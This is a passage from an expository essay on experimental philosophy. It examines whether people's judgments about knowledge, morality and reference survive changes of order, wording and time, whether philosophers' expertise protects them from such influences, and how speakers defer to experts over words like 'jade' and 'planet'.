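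The General Assembly in 2027 could provide a second case if a new definition comes to a vote. To measure the vote's effect, pollsters would have to choose one question now, without an introduction about what scientists think, and ask it of comparable samples before and after the Assembly. They would also need to ask about something the vote could not affect, such as whether a green bean is a fruit, to check that people's answers had not changed for other reasons.

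## Do people's answers stay the same when the order, the wording or the day changes?

People's answers can depend on what they read just before the question, how the options describe the same facts, the day, and how long they think. So pollsters who compare answers about Pluto before and after a vote are assuming that the answers would not have changed without the vote. Experimenters have studied these effects mostly with judgments about knowledge and morality, and only a few of their results concern what a word refers to.

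### What people read first

The best-known experiment on order is about the word "know", not reference. In its story, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that his estimates of the temperature are always right, though he is unaware of the change. He comes to believe that it is 71 degrees in his room, and it is. Does he know that it is? The philosopher Keith Lehrer invented the original version, about a man called Truetemp, to argue against reliabilism, the view that a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. Lehrer thought Truetemp's belief passes this test but is not knowledge.

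Swain, Alexander and Weinberg reported in 2008 that people's answers depended on what they had read just before. Participants were less willing to say that Charles knows the temperature after reading about a chemist who plainly knows that two cleaning products make a poisonous gas, and more willing after reading about a man who has a "special feeling" about a coin toss and happens to be right. Wright found the same pattern in 2010 with yes-or-no questions. Some philosophers took these results as a reason to distrust judgments about imaginary cases in general.

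*The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports failed attempts to repeat the 2008 result. Another team then tested 2,921 people online in three experiments. The first repeated the 2008 study, and the second and third repeated Wright's. The third used Lehrer's own version, in which a surgeon implants a thermometer in the man's head.

| What participants read first | 2008 study (scale of 1 to 5) | First repeat (scale of 1 to 5) | Second repeat (yes or no) | Third repeat (yes or no, Lehrer's version) |
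|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear case of knowledge | 2.4 | 3.47 | 41% | 65% |
| Nothing | 2.8 | 3.61 | 39% | 61% |
| A clear case of someone not knowing | 3.2 | 3.53 | 57% | 68% |

*Average agreement, or share of participants agreeing, that Charles knows the temperature.*

In 2008 the gap between the top and bottom rows was 0.8 of a point. In the first repeat, with 1,626 people, it was 0.06. A clear case of knowledge made little or no difference in any of the three repeats, but the story about the coin raised agreement by 18 points in the second. The team leaned towards calling this a fluke because the other experiments had found nothing like it. There is some support for that in the same experiment, where a story about fake barns also raised agreement, to 52%, although it had produced the lowest agreement in Wright's study, 26%. But the effect could also be real and limited to that particular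 story with a yes-or-no question.

Order effects on moral judgments have held up better. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, Nick sells Kathy a car and lies about a defect. Participants rated how immoral the lie was if the two were strangers, acquaintances or friends. The lie to a friend was rated worse than the lie to a stranger by 88% of participants when the stranger case came first, and by 66% when the friend case came first.

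Order has received much less attention in experiments on reference, but Devitt and Porter's study of the catoblepas, the beast that may have been a badly described wildebeest, includes a test. Of the participants who judged "Catoblepas did not really exist" first, 77% called it true, compared with 48% of those who had just judged the statement that catoblepas were real animals. With 31 people in each group, a gap of 29 points is unlikely to be chance, though its exact size is uncertain. The explanation also differs from the one proposed for Charles, where the earlier story was supposed to change the standard for knowledge by contrast. In the catoblepas study, people who had just agreed that the animals were real had a reason to reject the opposite statement.

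### The same facts in other words

A framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same facts produce different answers. In the standard example, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, health officials expect a disease to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72% of participants chose the certain programme. Others read that 400 people will die under the first programme, and that the second offers a one-in-three chance that nobody will die. Only 22% chose the certain programme, though its outcome is the same.

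McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants in total. All the experiments described a moral choice in positive or negative terms. Where different people read the two descriptions, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 after a correction for journals' tendency to publish striking results. With an effect of 0.22, if half the people who read one description approved of an action, about 59% of those who read the other would approve. The effect in the disease problem is therefore much larger than is typical.

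Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, proposed estimating how often a frame changes a person's answer from the gap between groups given different frames. The two orders of the car story gave 88% and 66%, so on her method there is a 22% chance that a given participant would have answered differently in the other order. McDonald and colleagues report that she put the overall share of unchanged answers at about 80%. She used this to defend moral judgments against Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that framing effects make them too unreliable to be justified without further support. His own example of an unacceptable risk of error was 45%.

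McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object that the gap between two groups is not the chance that one person's answer will change. In the car story, the gap is 22 points. Demaree-Cotton treats this as the share of people whom the order affects, which assumes that they all move in the same direction. But some people might move the other way, and their changes would cancel out in the totals. The two percentages would be the same if 34% of people judged the lie to a friend worse only when strangers came first and 12% did so only when friends came first, so that the order affected 46%. So between 22% and 46% of answers depended on the order, and Demaree-Cotton's estimate is the minimum.

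An experimenter can narrow this range by giving both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of moral framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, because they think comparisons between groups cannot show how far such effects extend. But people who recognise the second version may repeat their first answer to be consistent.

The catoblepas experiment shows how much the way statements are presented can matter. When separate groups each judged one of the two statements, their answers implied that at least 72% of people were disposed to accept both, sampling error aside. But only 48% accepted both when they read the statements one after the other, and only 5% did when they saw them side by side. Depending on the design, an experimenter could conclude that most people contradict themselves about catoblepas or that hardly anyone does.

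Rewording can change the question itself, and then a different answer is not a framing effect. Asking Americans whom John thinks he is talking about, instead of whom he is actually talking about, moved their answers about Gödel by up to 37 points, but a person can answer those two questions differently without making a mistake. The two statements about the catoblepas are closer to two framings of the same question, because one seems to deny what the other asserts.

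Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that framing can matter even when people's verdicts are fairly stable, because it also affects how strongly they hold them. In experiments that use rating scales, a small change of wording could therefore move average agreement from just above the midpoint to just below it without changing many people's minds. Several findings about "water", "scientist" and "wrong" depend on averages that close to the midpoint.

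### The same person on another day

A group's answers can stay almost the same while many of its members change theirs. Suppose that a share *p* of people say John is talking about the thief, and that a month later each person switches to the other answer with probability *r*. The new share is

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*.

If *p* is 0.58 and *r* is 0.15, the new share choosing the thief is 0.58 × 0.85 + 0.42 × 0.15, or 0.556. Out of 1,000 people, 580 first choose the thief. Of these, 87 switch to the discoverer, while 63 of the other 420 switch to the thief. So 150 people change their answers, but the number choosing the thief falls by only 24.

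Comparing two separate samples would almost never reveal this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 58% to 55.6%, a researcher would need about 6,700 people in each sample. Asking the same 100 people twice would show about 15 of them switching answers.

The formula also implies that if everyone switched at the same rate every month, any majority would slowly disappear, so a majority that lasts must have another explanation. Each month multiplies the majority's distance from 50% by 1 − 2*r*, which is 0.7 in the example. After five months, a 58% majority would shrink to about 51%.

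One possibility is that most people never switch and the rest guess. Suppose that 43% always choose the thief, 27% always choose the discoverer, and 30% choose at random each time. The thief then gets about 58% in every round, and about 15% of people still change their answers between one round and the next. To distinguish this pattern from one in which everyone is equally likely to switch, a researcher has to ask a third time. If everyone is equally likely to switch, about 15% of those who switched once will switch again. If some people are guessing, about half will. The difference would matter for reference, because if only the guessers switch, most people have a settled view about the name, even though they disagree.

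Psychologists have begun to test whether people's answers to moral dilemmas stay the same over time. *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (Stich and Machery, 2021) lists a longitudinal study of 195 people by Luke and Gawronski. Nobody appears to have done the same with the Gödel story. The nearest evidence comes from the 2004 experiment, in which 7 of the 31 Americans (23%) gave different kinds of answer to two Gödel stories in one sitting. A guesser would give the same kind of answer twice half the time, so if only guessers switched, about 45% of the group were guessing. But the stories had different characters and settings, and some students may have had a reason to treat them differently. The experiment also didn't test whether the students would give the same answer to the same story a month later.

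### Thinking it over

Philosophers who rely on judgments about cases often reply that first reactions don't count. Demaree-Cotton describes Robert Audi as holding that a moral intuition is justified when it follows certain sorts of reflection. If so, experiments in which people answer within a minute or two may miss the judgments that matter.

Most of the evidence on reflection compares people who differ in how carefully they tend to think. The usual measure is the set of reflection puzzles that participants in the twenty-country study of free will also attempted. In one of them, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, reanalysed that study's answers about free will.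 The incompatibilist answer was more common among people with the highest score on the puzzles (63%) than among those with the lowest possible score (42%).

That is a sizeable difference, and with 1,614 people it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But more than a third of the most reflective people still disagreed with the rest, so careful thinking does not produce agreement. The comparison also can't show that thinking changed anyone's answer, because people who solve puzzles well may differ from others in education or many other ways.

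One study tested whether thinking more changes people's answers by giving participants the puzzles before they judged trolley problems, in which a person can save several lives by sacrificing one. The puzzles were expected to make people think more carefully and be more willing to sacrifice the one. The study seemed to find an effect, but according to Knobe (2020), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, a repeat did not.

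This failure shows only that doing a few sums beforehand doesn't change people's moral judgments. Philosophers who appeal to reflection mean something else, such as considering the reasons on each side of the case itself. Cohnitz and Haukioja describe a first-year student who reflected in this way and decided after a while that XYZ was not water. Solving puzzles about bats and balls is not that kind of reflection. The catoblepas participants came closer to it, because those who could compare the two statements mostly stopped accepting both, though they still disagreed over which one was true.

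An experiment on reflection also has to allow for people who would have changed their answers anyway. Suppose participants judge the Gödel story, write down the best argument for each answer, and judge it again, and 15% change their minds. The arguments might have caused the changes, or the same number might have switched without them. Telling these apart would require a second group that answers twice without writing anything.

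### Are people's judgments surprisingly stable?

Knobe argues that people's judgments are stable across situations, though many experimental philosophers used to think that small features of the surroundings could change them. He cites failures to confirm such effects, both in the research about Charles and in research on disgust. In one study, participants who washed their hands after watching a disgusting film scene made milder moral judgments, an effect of 0.85 standard deviations. When other researchers repeated the study, the effect was 0.01. A meta-analysis of 51 studies of disgust, with 5,102 participants, found a small average effect of 0.11, which disappeared after a correction for unpublished results. Knobe says he had expected the opposite in every case and can't explain the results.

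He makes the same claim about groups of people. In his reanalysis of the answers about free will, 47% of participants said that people in a determined universe could have free will and 53% said they could not, with no significant difference between regions of the world. A study of 14 philosophical cases found a difference between men and women in only one. The other 13 included Twin Earth, where men were divided over whether "water" means the same on both planets, and women were divided in the same way.

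Knobe separates instability, where the same question gets different answers from different groups or in different situations, from inconsistency, where the answers to two questions cannot both be right. He does not claim that people agree or that they are consistent. He thinks the two answers about Universe A, that nobody there can be responsible and that Bill is, are inconsistent but may each be stable. Knobe makes the same point about framing on The Experimental Philosophy Blog. Someone can prefer a certain programme to a gamble when its outcome is described as 200 people saved, prefer the gamble when the same outcome is described as 400 people dying, and be sure that the right choice must be the same in both cases. All three judgments can persist, as a visual illusion persists after people learn that it is one.

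The dispute over stability is partly about what counts as instability. An answer that changes with the wording of the question is unstable in the ordinary sense, but Knobe's claim covers only cases where the wording stays exactly the same. The changes of wording that had the largest effects on answers about "Gödel", "catoblepas" and "free will" are therefore not evidence against his claim.

Stich and Machery reject the claim about groups. They were answering an earlier paper, from 2019, in which Knobe cited 30 studies by 91 researchers, with 12,696 participants in total. They call his list "cherry-picked" and offer their own list of 100 studies that report differences between groups, on moral judgments, knowledge, free will, reference and other topics. These studies have over 40 million participants, but Stich and Machery point out that nearly all of them come from three very large studies.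 The other 97 studies have about 93,000.

Stich and Machery's list is good evidence that groups differ, which Knobe had not denied. It can't show how common the differences are, because Stich and Machery included a study only if it had found one. Knobe's list has the opposite problem. The two sides also define groups differently. Stich and Machery count differences in personality and thinking style, and Knobe accepts that many of these are real. He denies only that differences between cultures, sexes and age groups are large and widespread.

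A better test would repeat a set of published studies chosen without regard to what they had found about groups. The reproducibility project in experimental philosophy comes closest. A large team repeated 40 studies and got the original result in about three quarters of them. According to Knobe, 90% of the studies that varied the text of a story replicated. Studies that compared groups of people, or that changed something outside the text, often did not.

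In the comments on Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?*, Machery, who helped write up the project, warned against reading much into this. Only four of the studies compared groups. One of them originally found no link between personality and people's judgments, and counted as a failed replication because the repeat did find one. Another was the original Gödel experiment, whose result several other teams have reproduced. Justin Sytsma added that researchers already knew its question was ambiguous, and that clearer versions had given more consistent results.

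Machery also thought that a third attempt to repeat a study failed because its sample was too small. Christopher Grau and Cynthia Pury had reported that people's answers about reference were related to their attitudes to love. The team repeating their study recruited 422 people, which gave them a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, about 0.41 standard deviations. But journals tend to publish studies in which chance has made an effect look larger than it is. Machery calculated that if the true effect was 0.2, the team had only about a 50% chance of finding it. Jonathan Phillips at first put the chance at 83%, then realised that he had assumed 422 people in each group instead of in total, and accepted that the team could have missed a modest effect. According to Stich and Machery, a later study with 715 people showed that the team had missed a real effect.

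Knobe replied that if the effect is that small, philosophers still have to ask whether it matters. He accepts that cultures really differ on the name "Gödel", but thinks the disagreement within each culture is more important. He pooled the raw answers to all the stories about reference in the meta-analysis and found that 56% of Western answers and 45% of Asian answers were causal-historical.

Knobe suggests that disagreement within a culture might also support the philosophical conclusions drawn from cultural differences, such as the case against arguments from reference, though he leaves this open. Stich and Machery think the division between ordinary people and professional philosophers may be more important. Some of the studies on Knobe's list found that people in many cultures agree with each other and disagree with professional philosophers.

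## Do experts answer differently, and do other people defer to them?

Philosophers whose judgments differ from ordinary people's can reply that they are the experts. This reply, the expertise defence, often relies on an analogy with mathematics and physics. Rini explains in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* that nobody doubts a judgment in those fields just because untrained people get it wrong, and defenders think philosophy should work the same way. Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010) point out in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?* that the defence depends on the empirical claim that philosophical training protects people from the mistakes untrained people make.

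### Nine kinds of language expert

Michael Devitt argued in 2011 that people's quick judgments about what a word refers to depend on their beliefs about language, so people with better beliefs should judge better, as a radiologist sees more in an X-ray than a patient does. He thinks ordinary people are probably right about simple cases, but that philosophers are "much more expert (which is not to say, very expert!)".

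Machery (2012), in *Expertise and Intuitions about Reference*, doubts that philosophers' intuitions about reference are more reliable than other people's. Philosophers disagree deeply about reference, so their theories may be no better than ordinary people's vague ideas. Even a good theory may be too complicated to apply at a glance. Statisticians, for example, have excellent theories but need calculations to apply them to complex data, and Machery thinks their unaided guesses are no better than anyone else's. He also cites a study of grammar by Culbertson and Gross, in which people judged whether 73 sentences were acceptable. People with extensive training in syntax agreed with one another no more than cognitive scientists who had none. People with neither kind of training agreed less.

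Machery then tested experts on reference, recruiting linguists and philosophers of language by email and mailing list. He sorted 272 of them into nine fields and compared them with 26 other people with at least a bachelor's degree. Everyone read the story in which Tsu Ch'ung Chih steals an astronomer's discovery, and said whom Ivy is "actually talking about" when she uses his name. The question used one of the clearer wordings from earlier experiments.

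| Field | Causal-historical answers | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | 89% | 35 |
| Phonology and phonetics | 88% | 32 |
| Computational linguistics | 86% | 28 |
| Philosophy of language | 84% | 31 |
| Psycholinguistics and neurolinguistics | 75% | 48 |
| Sociolinguistics | 71% | 31 |
| Syntax and morphology | 68% | 31 |
| Discourse analysis | 67% | 18 |
| Historical linguistics | 67% | 18 |
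| Educated lay people | 77% | 26 |

*Answers to the Tsu Ch'ung Chih story in Machery's study.*

Machery compared two sets of experts. Among philosophers of language and semanticists, who have probably read Kripke, 86% gave the causal-historical answer. Among discourse analysts, historical linguists and sociolinguists, who pay more attention to the descriptions that people associate with words, 69% gave that answer. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and lay people fell in between. Machery reasoned that if expertise improved judgment, it would move all experts in the same direction. Since it seemed to move the two groups in opposite directions, he concluded that training in a field probably biases people towards that field's assumptions.

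The evidence for this is thin. Neither set of experts differed significantly from the 26 lay people, so the study doesn't establish that training changed anyone's answers in either direction. Machery's explanation also doesn't account for the other fields. Phonologists, who study the sounds of speech, gave the causal-historical answer about as often as semanticists did, and the rate among syntacticians was about as low as among historical linguists. Chance would produce gaps this large among the nine groups nearly one time in five if field made no difference. Experts overall gave the causal-historical answer 78% of the time and lay people 77%, so the data fit the simpler idea that expertise makes little difference to this judgment.

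Devitt (2012), in *Semantic Epistemology*, replied that Machery's claim about experts lacks theoretical and empirical support. He added that how people use names is the evidence for whether anyone's judgments about names are reliable. By that standard, the majority in every field did well, because nearly everyone who wrote about Tsu Ch'ung Chih in Devitt's later experiment with Porot used the name for the thief. But lay people did about as well, so expertise could add little. Machery (2012), in the same exchange, noted that linguists' judgments are often identical to lay people's, perhaps because the examples are so simple that they require very little expertise.

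### What philosophers believe

Experts can agree about a case but disagree about the theory that explains it. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of philosophers around the world. Of the 7,685 invited, 1,785 (23%) completed it. Respondents could accept or lean towards an answer, and could choose more than one.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Theory of reference | Causal 46%, descriptive 22%, deflationary 15%, other 22% |
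| Proper names | Millian 39%, Fregean 36%, other 25% |
| Mental content | Externalism 58%, internalism 26%, other 20% |
| Free will | Compatibilism 59%, libertarianism 19%, no free will 11%, other 11% |
| Race | Social 63%, biological 19%, unreal 15%, other 13% |
| Race categories | Eliminate 40%, revise 32%, preserve 8%, other 21% |

*Philosophers' answers in the 2020 survey by Bourget and Chalmers.*

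The first question is closest to the experiments on names. (Deflationists think there is little to say about reference beyond truisms like "'Gödel' refers to Gödel".) Most philosophers share Kripke's judgment about Gödel, but fewer than half of those who answered the question favoured a causal theory. Someone who deferred to philosophers would therefore get a fairly clear answer on who John is talking about, but no agreed explanation of why.

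The question about proper names concerns what a name adds to the meaning of a sentence. Millians, who follow John Stuart Mill, say that it adds only its bearer, while Fregeans, who follow Gottlob Frege, say that it also adds a way of thinking about the bearer. Neither view alone settles the Gödel case, because a Fregean can accept that a chain of uses connects the name to the thief.

Externalists about mental content think that what people's thoughts are about depends partly on their surroundings. They usually argue for this with Putnam's Twin Earth example, in which two people with the same inner lives could be thinking about different liquids. A majority of 58% is well short of the consensus that older descriptions of the example suggested.

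Libertarians about free will believe that people are free and that their choices are undetermined. If scientists proved determinism, libertarians should therefore stop believing in free will or change what they mean by it. If two people each adopted the view on free will of a randomly chosen philosopher, they would end up with the same view about 41% of the time, counting "other" as one view.

The survey's two questions about race show that people's views about what exists need not settle what they want to do with a word. Only 15% said that race is unreal, but 40% wanted to eliminate race categories, that is, to get rid of them rather than to deny that races exist. Unless very different people answered the two questions, many respondents must think that race is real, as a social category, and that people should stop sorting each other by it.

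These figures come mainly from English-speaking, analytic philosophers. More than half of the respondents worked in the United States, and four in five described their tradition as analytic. Among people who had also answered in 2009, support for most positions changed by less than two percentage points relative to the alternatives. Bourget and Chalmers take this to support the impression that philosophers seldom change their minds, but totals can stay stable when individuals switch in opposite directions.

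### Does training protect against irrelevant influences?

Experts in a difficult field may disagree for good reasons, so disagreement alone doesn't refute the expertise defence. But it would be a serious problem for the defence if philosophers' judgments depended on the order in which they read two stories. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that order affected philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's. They then looked for conditions that would reduce the effect.

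Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, each of which kills one person. In one, a switch diverts the boxcar onto that person's track. In the other, someone either pushes a hiker in front of the boxcar or pulls a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor. The share of participants who rated the switch and pushing cases the same was 24% when the switch case came first and 45% when the pushing case came first. The order affected philosophers' answers about as much as other academics'.

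Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the others over the boxcar cases, but the order effect was no smaller. It was also no smaller among philosophers who reported expertise on these very problems, or who said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two boxcar cases the same when the switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. Among other philosophers, the figure rose from 42% to 52%. There were only 99 specialists, so their larger shift may be due to chance.

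The same people then judged versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Among the philosophers, 32% chose the gamble over the programme with a certain outcome when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79% did when they described how many would die. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%. Sampling error aside, at least 47% of the philosophers would have answered differently if they had read the other description.

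The psychologist David Mandel defends these answers by arguing that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The two descriptions would then differ, and it would be reasonable to respond to them differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the gap should then have been just as large in the second problem people read, since the wording was the same, but answers there were closer to an even split. They also think experts on framing would know that the numbers were meant to be exact.

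The cases also influenced philosophers' principles to some extent. Those who had read the trapdoor case were more likely than those who had read the pushing case to say that it is morally better to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way (32% against 22%). Other academics showed no detectable effect. This matters for testing theories against cases, because a philosopher who adjusts a principle to fit a distorted judgment builds the distortion into the principle. In the earlier study, order had also affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine that killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect, but the later study did not replicate this.

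*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann 2021) gives defenders of expert judgment slightly more support. Ethicists and lay people read five moral stories, each with a different kind of framing. In one, Carl can make noises to divert a shark from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated the claim that he should do so, with the result described either as the five being saved or as the fisherman being killed. Across all five stories, framing affected both groups, and the difference between the groups was not significant. When the stories were analysed separately, only the framing of the disease problem significantly affected ethicists, while lay people also responded to the wording of the shark story.

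Horvath and Wiegmann regard this as a real but limited advantage for the ethicists. A defender of philosophers' expertise could claim that they resist particular influences on particular kinds of case, but only after experiments had shown which influences and which cases. Even the advantage in the shark story is uncertain. Wiegmann acknowledged that the lay result would not remain significant after correction for multiple tests, though he would bet that it would replicate.

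These are all moral judgments, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman leave open whether the same influences affect philosophers' judgments about other subjects. Native language may be more relevant to reference. In *The Reliability of Armchair Intuitions*, Vaesen and Peterson (2013) report two studies, of 573 and 203 trained philosophers, in which native English speakers judged differently from native speakers of Dutch, German or Swedish. They conclude that a theory based on philosophers' judgments may not hold beyond the language of the philosophers who developed it.

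A difference between languages need not be a bias, though. The order of two stories can't change what a word means, but a word and its translation may differ in meaning, in which case each group could be right about its own word. That would be a more serious problem for a philosopher who uses judgments about an English word to support a theory meant for every language.

Philosophers may also have their own dialect. Starmans and Friedman (2020), in *Expert or Esoteric?*, found that academics in many disciplines attribute knowledge much as lay people do, but philosophers do not. Non-philosophers became much less willing to say that someone knows something when reminded that the person could be wrong, but the reminder did not affect philosophers. If a philosopher's theory uses "know" in its ordinary sense, this difference is a reason to be cautious about philosophers' judgments. Knowing more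 about words doesn't necessarily make people more accurate either. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* quotes a study by Eugen Fischer and colleagues in which philosophers differed from lay people in their grasp of concepts but were not appreciably more accurate.

### Deferring about a thing and about a word

The expertise defence concerns experts on language, but in everyday life people defer to experts on the things that words refer to. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but thought his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. On this view, a speaker can talk about jade without being able to recognise it.

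Experts can tell people what a thing is like and whether a word applies to it. People often accept what experts say about the thing itself. Most participants did so in Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja's study of invented kinds, though many in its pilot refused to believe the scientists.

Evidence about the second kind is scarcer. The American voters who said that Pluto should still be a planet were rejecting a ruling about a word. Experts also don't always follow their own findings when they talk. The Italian chemists knew that many drinks are mostly H2O but still didn't call them water.

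People who do want to defer have to choose an expert, and that choice can decide the answer. Someone who asks a mineralogist whether a bangle is jade assumes that its composition matters. Someone else might ask a jeweller, who knows what buyers expect when something is sold as jade. Neither expert can say which of them was the right one to ask, because that depends on what the customer meant by "jade".

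Courts face the same choice and have to settle it. If a country taxed imports of "jade", lawyers could argue for the word's everyday meaning, which covers nephrite and jadeite, or for a technical meaning set by mineralogists or the gem trade. If dealers had adopted "fei cui" for jadeite, as some gemmologists want, an importer of jadeite could argue that the trade no longer calls it jade. If the country also published its laws in Chinese and used *yù*, agate might be taxable under the Chinese version but not the English one.

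A law's purpose can help with the choice. A luxury tax gives no reason to distinguish two equally expensive stones, but a mine safety rule might if the minerals were dangerous in different ways. Ordinary readers may already consider purpose, which is one possible explanation for why people in the Twin Earth experiments were slightly more willing to count XYZ as water under a town's regulations than in a science department.

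### When the experts disagree

Deferring to experts gives a single answer about what a word refers to only if speakers defer to the same experts and those experts agree. Few of the words in the experiments meet both conditions.

| Word | Experts whom people might follow | What the experts say |
|---|---|---|
| "Phlogiston" | Chemists | No such substance exists |
| "Jade" | Mineralogists, jewellers, gemmologists | There are two minerals, but the experts differ over what to call them |
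| "Planet" | Astronomers, planetary geologists | They disagree about the definition |
| "Free will" | Philosophers, perhaps neuroscientists | Philosophers are divided |
| "Race" | Biologists, social scientists, philosophers | Most philosophers say race is social, and a minority say it is biological or unreal |
| "Wrong" | No obvious group | Among philosophers, 62% are moral realists and 26% anti-realists |

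*Examples of words and the experts who might settle what they refer to. The figures for "wrong" are from Bourget and Chalmers.*

"Phlogiston" is the easiest case, because only chemists used the word seriously and they came to agree. "Catoblepas" is harder, because zoologists could agree about every animal involved and still not know whether medieval writers were describing wildebeest inaccurately or describing no real animal.

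Split words pose a further difficulty because the experts' discovery often creates the problem. A European who deferred to a mineralogist about "jade" would have heard of one material before Damour's analysis and two afterwards, and the chemistry did not determine which deserved the name.

A speaker might accept what experts say about a word only as long as the experts are still talking about the thing the speaker cares about. This would explain why the same person might accept a chemist's verdict on a bottle of white powder and ignore a botanist who says that a green bean is a fruit. It would also mean that experts' authority over a word depends partly on what ordinary people use the word for. An experimenter could test this by describing a unanimous expert ruling about an unfamiliar mineral, varying only whether the people in the story use the mineral for jewellery or for making acid, and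 asking whether those people should change what they call it.
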